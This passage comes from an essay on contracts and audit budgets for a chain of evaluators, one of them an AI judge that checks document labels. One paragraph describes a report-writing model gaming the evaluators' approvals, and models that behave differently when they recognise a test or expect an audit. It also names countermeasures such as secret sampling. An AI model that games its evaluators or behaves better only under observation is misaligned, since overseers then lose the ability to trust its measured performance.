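A logical test would not have caught this fault, because a collection with no handwritten letters is possible in principle. The ContrAgent software of Xiao and colleagues, for example, checks whether each assumption can hold at all and whether all the contracts in a library can apply together. A better test is to ask for a past evaluation in which every assumption held. Agarwal and colleagues also list a guideline from chip verification that reduces the risk, which is to start with as few assumptions as possible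 so that none accidentally excludes a real fault.

### How often each evaluator may be wrong

Suppose Overlap, Labels, Rate and Final may break their contracts in at most 1%, 2%, 0.5% and 1% of evaluations, respectively. By the additive bound, the tree approves a false claim in at most 4.5% of evaluations if the outside records are right.

This is a share of all evaluations, and the share of approvals that are false can be much larger. If the tree approves only 10 of every 100 reports, as many as 4.5 of those 10 could be wrong on average.

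An expert can check whether an evaluator stays within its budget by auditing a random sample of its past verdicts, carefully redoing the work behind each one. If the evaluator's failure rate is f, the probability that n independent audits find no failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. For f = 1%, this probability first drops below 5% at 299 audits, which is why the earlier figure was about 300 tests for a 1% bound at 95% confidence.

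Four bounds, each with 95% confidence, could all be right as little as 80% of the time. For 95% confidence in all four together, each can have at most a 1.25% chance of being wrong. Establishing a 1% bound at that level takes 437 audits. The table applies the same calculation to the whole budget.

| Evaluator | Failure budget | Audits for this bound alone | Audits for all four bounds together |
|---|---|---|---|
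| Overlap | 1% | 299 | 437 |
| Labels | 2% | 149 | 217 |
| Rate | 0.5% | 598 | 875 |
| Final | 1% | 299 | 437 |
| Total | 4.5% | 1,345 | 1,966 |

These numbers hold only if the audits find no failures. A plan that allows one failure needs 473 audits instead of 299, and the auditors must choose the plan before they start.

The audits are separate from the pages that Labels inspects in each evaluation. Suppose Labels sets aside half of its 2% budget for an unlucky sample and half for its own mistakes. To show that at most 0.3% of the labels are wrong, it has to inspect 1,533 random pages and find no wrong label. It may have to inspect more if it uses an AI judge. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), which examined labels in image tests, reports that its AI judges missed about a third of the wrong labels that a human annotator found. With a judge like that, Labels would have to inspect about 2,300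 pages.

A guarantee for each type of page would take even more checks. In the tobacco collection, the share of wrong labels ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters, so an average can hide a category with many wrong labels. In experiments on an image collection, *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) needed a median of 3,850 checks to certify label precision for the three worst classes with its best method.

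Auditors should count only the cases in which the evaluator's assumptions held. In their robot study, Damera and colleagues count a failure against a component only if its assumption had held up to that moment, and they mark failures after the assumption breaks as "vacuous". Suppose auditors examine 300 verdicts from Rate, but the labels were good enough in only 60 of them. If Rate succeeded in all 60, the auditors can claim only that its failure rate on good labels is below about 4.9%. The other 240 verdicts are not evidence of how Rate performs on good labels. If Labels later improves, Rate will receive good labels much more often, and any failures the audit missed will matter more.

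The calculation also requires future cases to resemble the sample. Damera and colleagues ran one of the unsafe controllers in 30 standard scenarios, and it succeeded in all of them. By the same formula, this gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 9.5%. They then searched for a difficult setting within the limits of the other components' contracts. In that setting, the controller came too close to the worker in 6 of 22 runs, once to within 0.14 metres.

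A model that writes the reports and trains on the tree's approvals carries out a similar search, so the old failure rate no longer applies. A model evaluator may also adapt. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites experiments in which models recognised that they were being tested and changed their behaviour. An evaluator might therefore work more carefully when it expects an audit. Auditors can reduce the problem by choosing cases secretly after the verdicts are in, keeping the results out of training, and starting a new sample after each update to either model. Even then, they would be measuring past behaviour, which may differ from future behaviour.

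### Replacing an evaluator

Suppose the company wants an AI judge to take over Labels from a team of people. The new contract must refine the old one: it must assume no more and promise no less. In practice the company has to check four things:

1. The judge can handle every page that the old contract covered.
2. Its assumptions already follow from other guarantees or outside records.
3. Its guarantee implies the old one, with the same criteria and the same limit of 0.3%.
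4. Its failure rate is within 2% on cases where the old assumptions held.

A judge that cannot read handwriting fails the first check, even if it reads typed pages better than people do. The company could send handwritten pages to people and use the judge for the rest, then test whether the two together refine the old contract. Damera and colleagues note the same problem in SysML v2, a language for describing engineering designs. A specialised version of a requirement may add assumptions, so it is not necessarily a refinement.

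If the new judge passes, nobody has to repeat the audits of Rate and Final, because they rely only on the guarantee from Labels. One exception is when the judge shares a weakness with another evaluator that was supposed to provide independent evidence.

### Contracts in ordinary language

A program can confirm that Rate used the right files and divided correctly, but it can't prove that a page is a letter. Larson and Leach's annotators did not always agree, even with written criteria. On a sample from five categories, their agreement score was 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Many of the wrong labels were at the boundary between letters and memos, which the criteria often left unclear.

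Some vague terms can be replaced with precise ones. In a travel example from *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, an agent may book only hotels with a rating of at least 7 and may spend at most 2,000 in total. A small program checks a proof of these conditions before each action. However, a hotel can have a rating of 8 and still be unsuitable. Xiao and colleagues use a language model to translate written rules into formulas and then back into ordinary language, so that people can spot mistakes. For one set of customer-service policies, they included the 37 rules that a program could check from the agent's actions and left out those that needed other facts.

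In *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, nikomatsakis (2026), a programmer at Amazon, suggests keeping evidence files for judgments that cannot be handled this way. Whenever an AI agent decides that a requirement is met, it must record the inputs it used and its reasons. An automatic test checks that the file exists and that the inputs have not changed. If an input changes, the test fails and the agent has to reconsider. The test cannot assess the reasons, but another agent or a person can review them later. The method is experimental, and persuasive reasons may still be wrong.

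For Labels, this means a change to the criteria for "letter" would automatically reopen every decision that relied on them. Without recorded reasons, a reviewer would have to start again. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* acknowledges in its notes that reviewers recorded 13 corrections without giving reasons, rather than inventing reasons afterwards.

Evaluators can also treat doubtful cases as failures. Labels, for example, can count every page it is unsure about as wrong. If the total stays within 0.3%, the ambiguity doesn't affect the claim. If it doesn't, the right verdict is "not established", and someone has to clarify the criteria. In the tobacco collection, counting the unsure pages as wrong would raise the share of wrong labels only from 10.5% to 11.5%.

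Damera and colleagues gave a language model a third version of the controller's task, which described the neighbours' limits in words instead of formulas. The model chose a safe design from the menu. This was only one choice by one model, but it suggests that including the neighbours' assumptions matters more than writing them in symbols.

### When contracts cost more than they save

Writing four contracts for a single report is probably a waste of time if an expert could judge the report in two days. Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition", in which an agent delegates a subtask only if someone can verify the result precisely, and otherwise splits it further. They accept that below some level of complexity, negotiating, writing and checking contracts takes more effort than the task is worth. nikomatsakis makes a similar point about proofs, that people won't bother with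 one if it is more trouble than the mistake it would prevent.

Some invented figures show when contracts might save time. Suppose an expert needs 16 hours to judge a report directly, but only one hour when the tree produces most of the evaluation. The contracts take 40 hours to write, and each of the 1,966 audits takes an hour. The tree saves 15 hours per report, so the company recovers these 2,006 hours after 134 reports. But it needs at least 875 past evaluations before it can finish auditing Rate, so the full method suits only organisations that judge many similar reports.

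The company can do this with much less work. Rate's task is arithmetic, so a tested program can do it, and engineers can verify the program instead of auditing hundreds of its verdicts. Labels can inspect a sample. Larson and Leach needed seven volunteers and about two years to review all 400,000 pages, but their earlier estimate from 16,000 pages was less than one percentage point too low. A sample that accurate would be enough to reject the 98.8% claim, but not to confirm a limit of 0.3%.

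Evidence from formal verification is mixed on whether splitting a system reduces the work of checking it. Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke got discouraging results with automatically divided systems. *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023), which studied what groups of robots in a model factory can achieve, found that checking by component handled distinctly more complex systems than checking the whole model. Neither result is much evidence about human judgments, where nobody has compared the work involved.

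Experts who judge the whole report directly also make mistakes, and the company would need similar audits to learn how often. For a single important report, it would be less work to skip the budget and the audits and write down only what each evaluator takes from the others. In the example, that list would fit on a page and would be enough to show that Overlap and Labels relied on each other and used "duplicate" in different senses.
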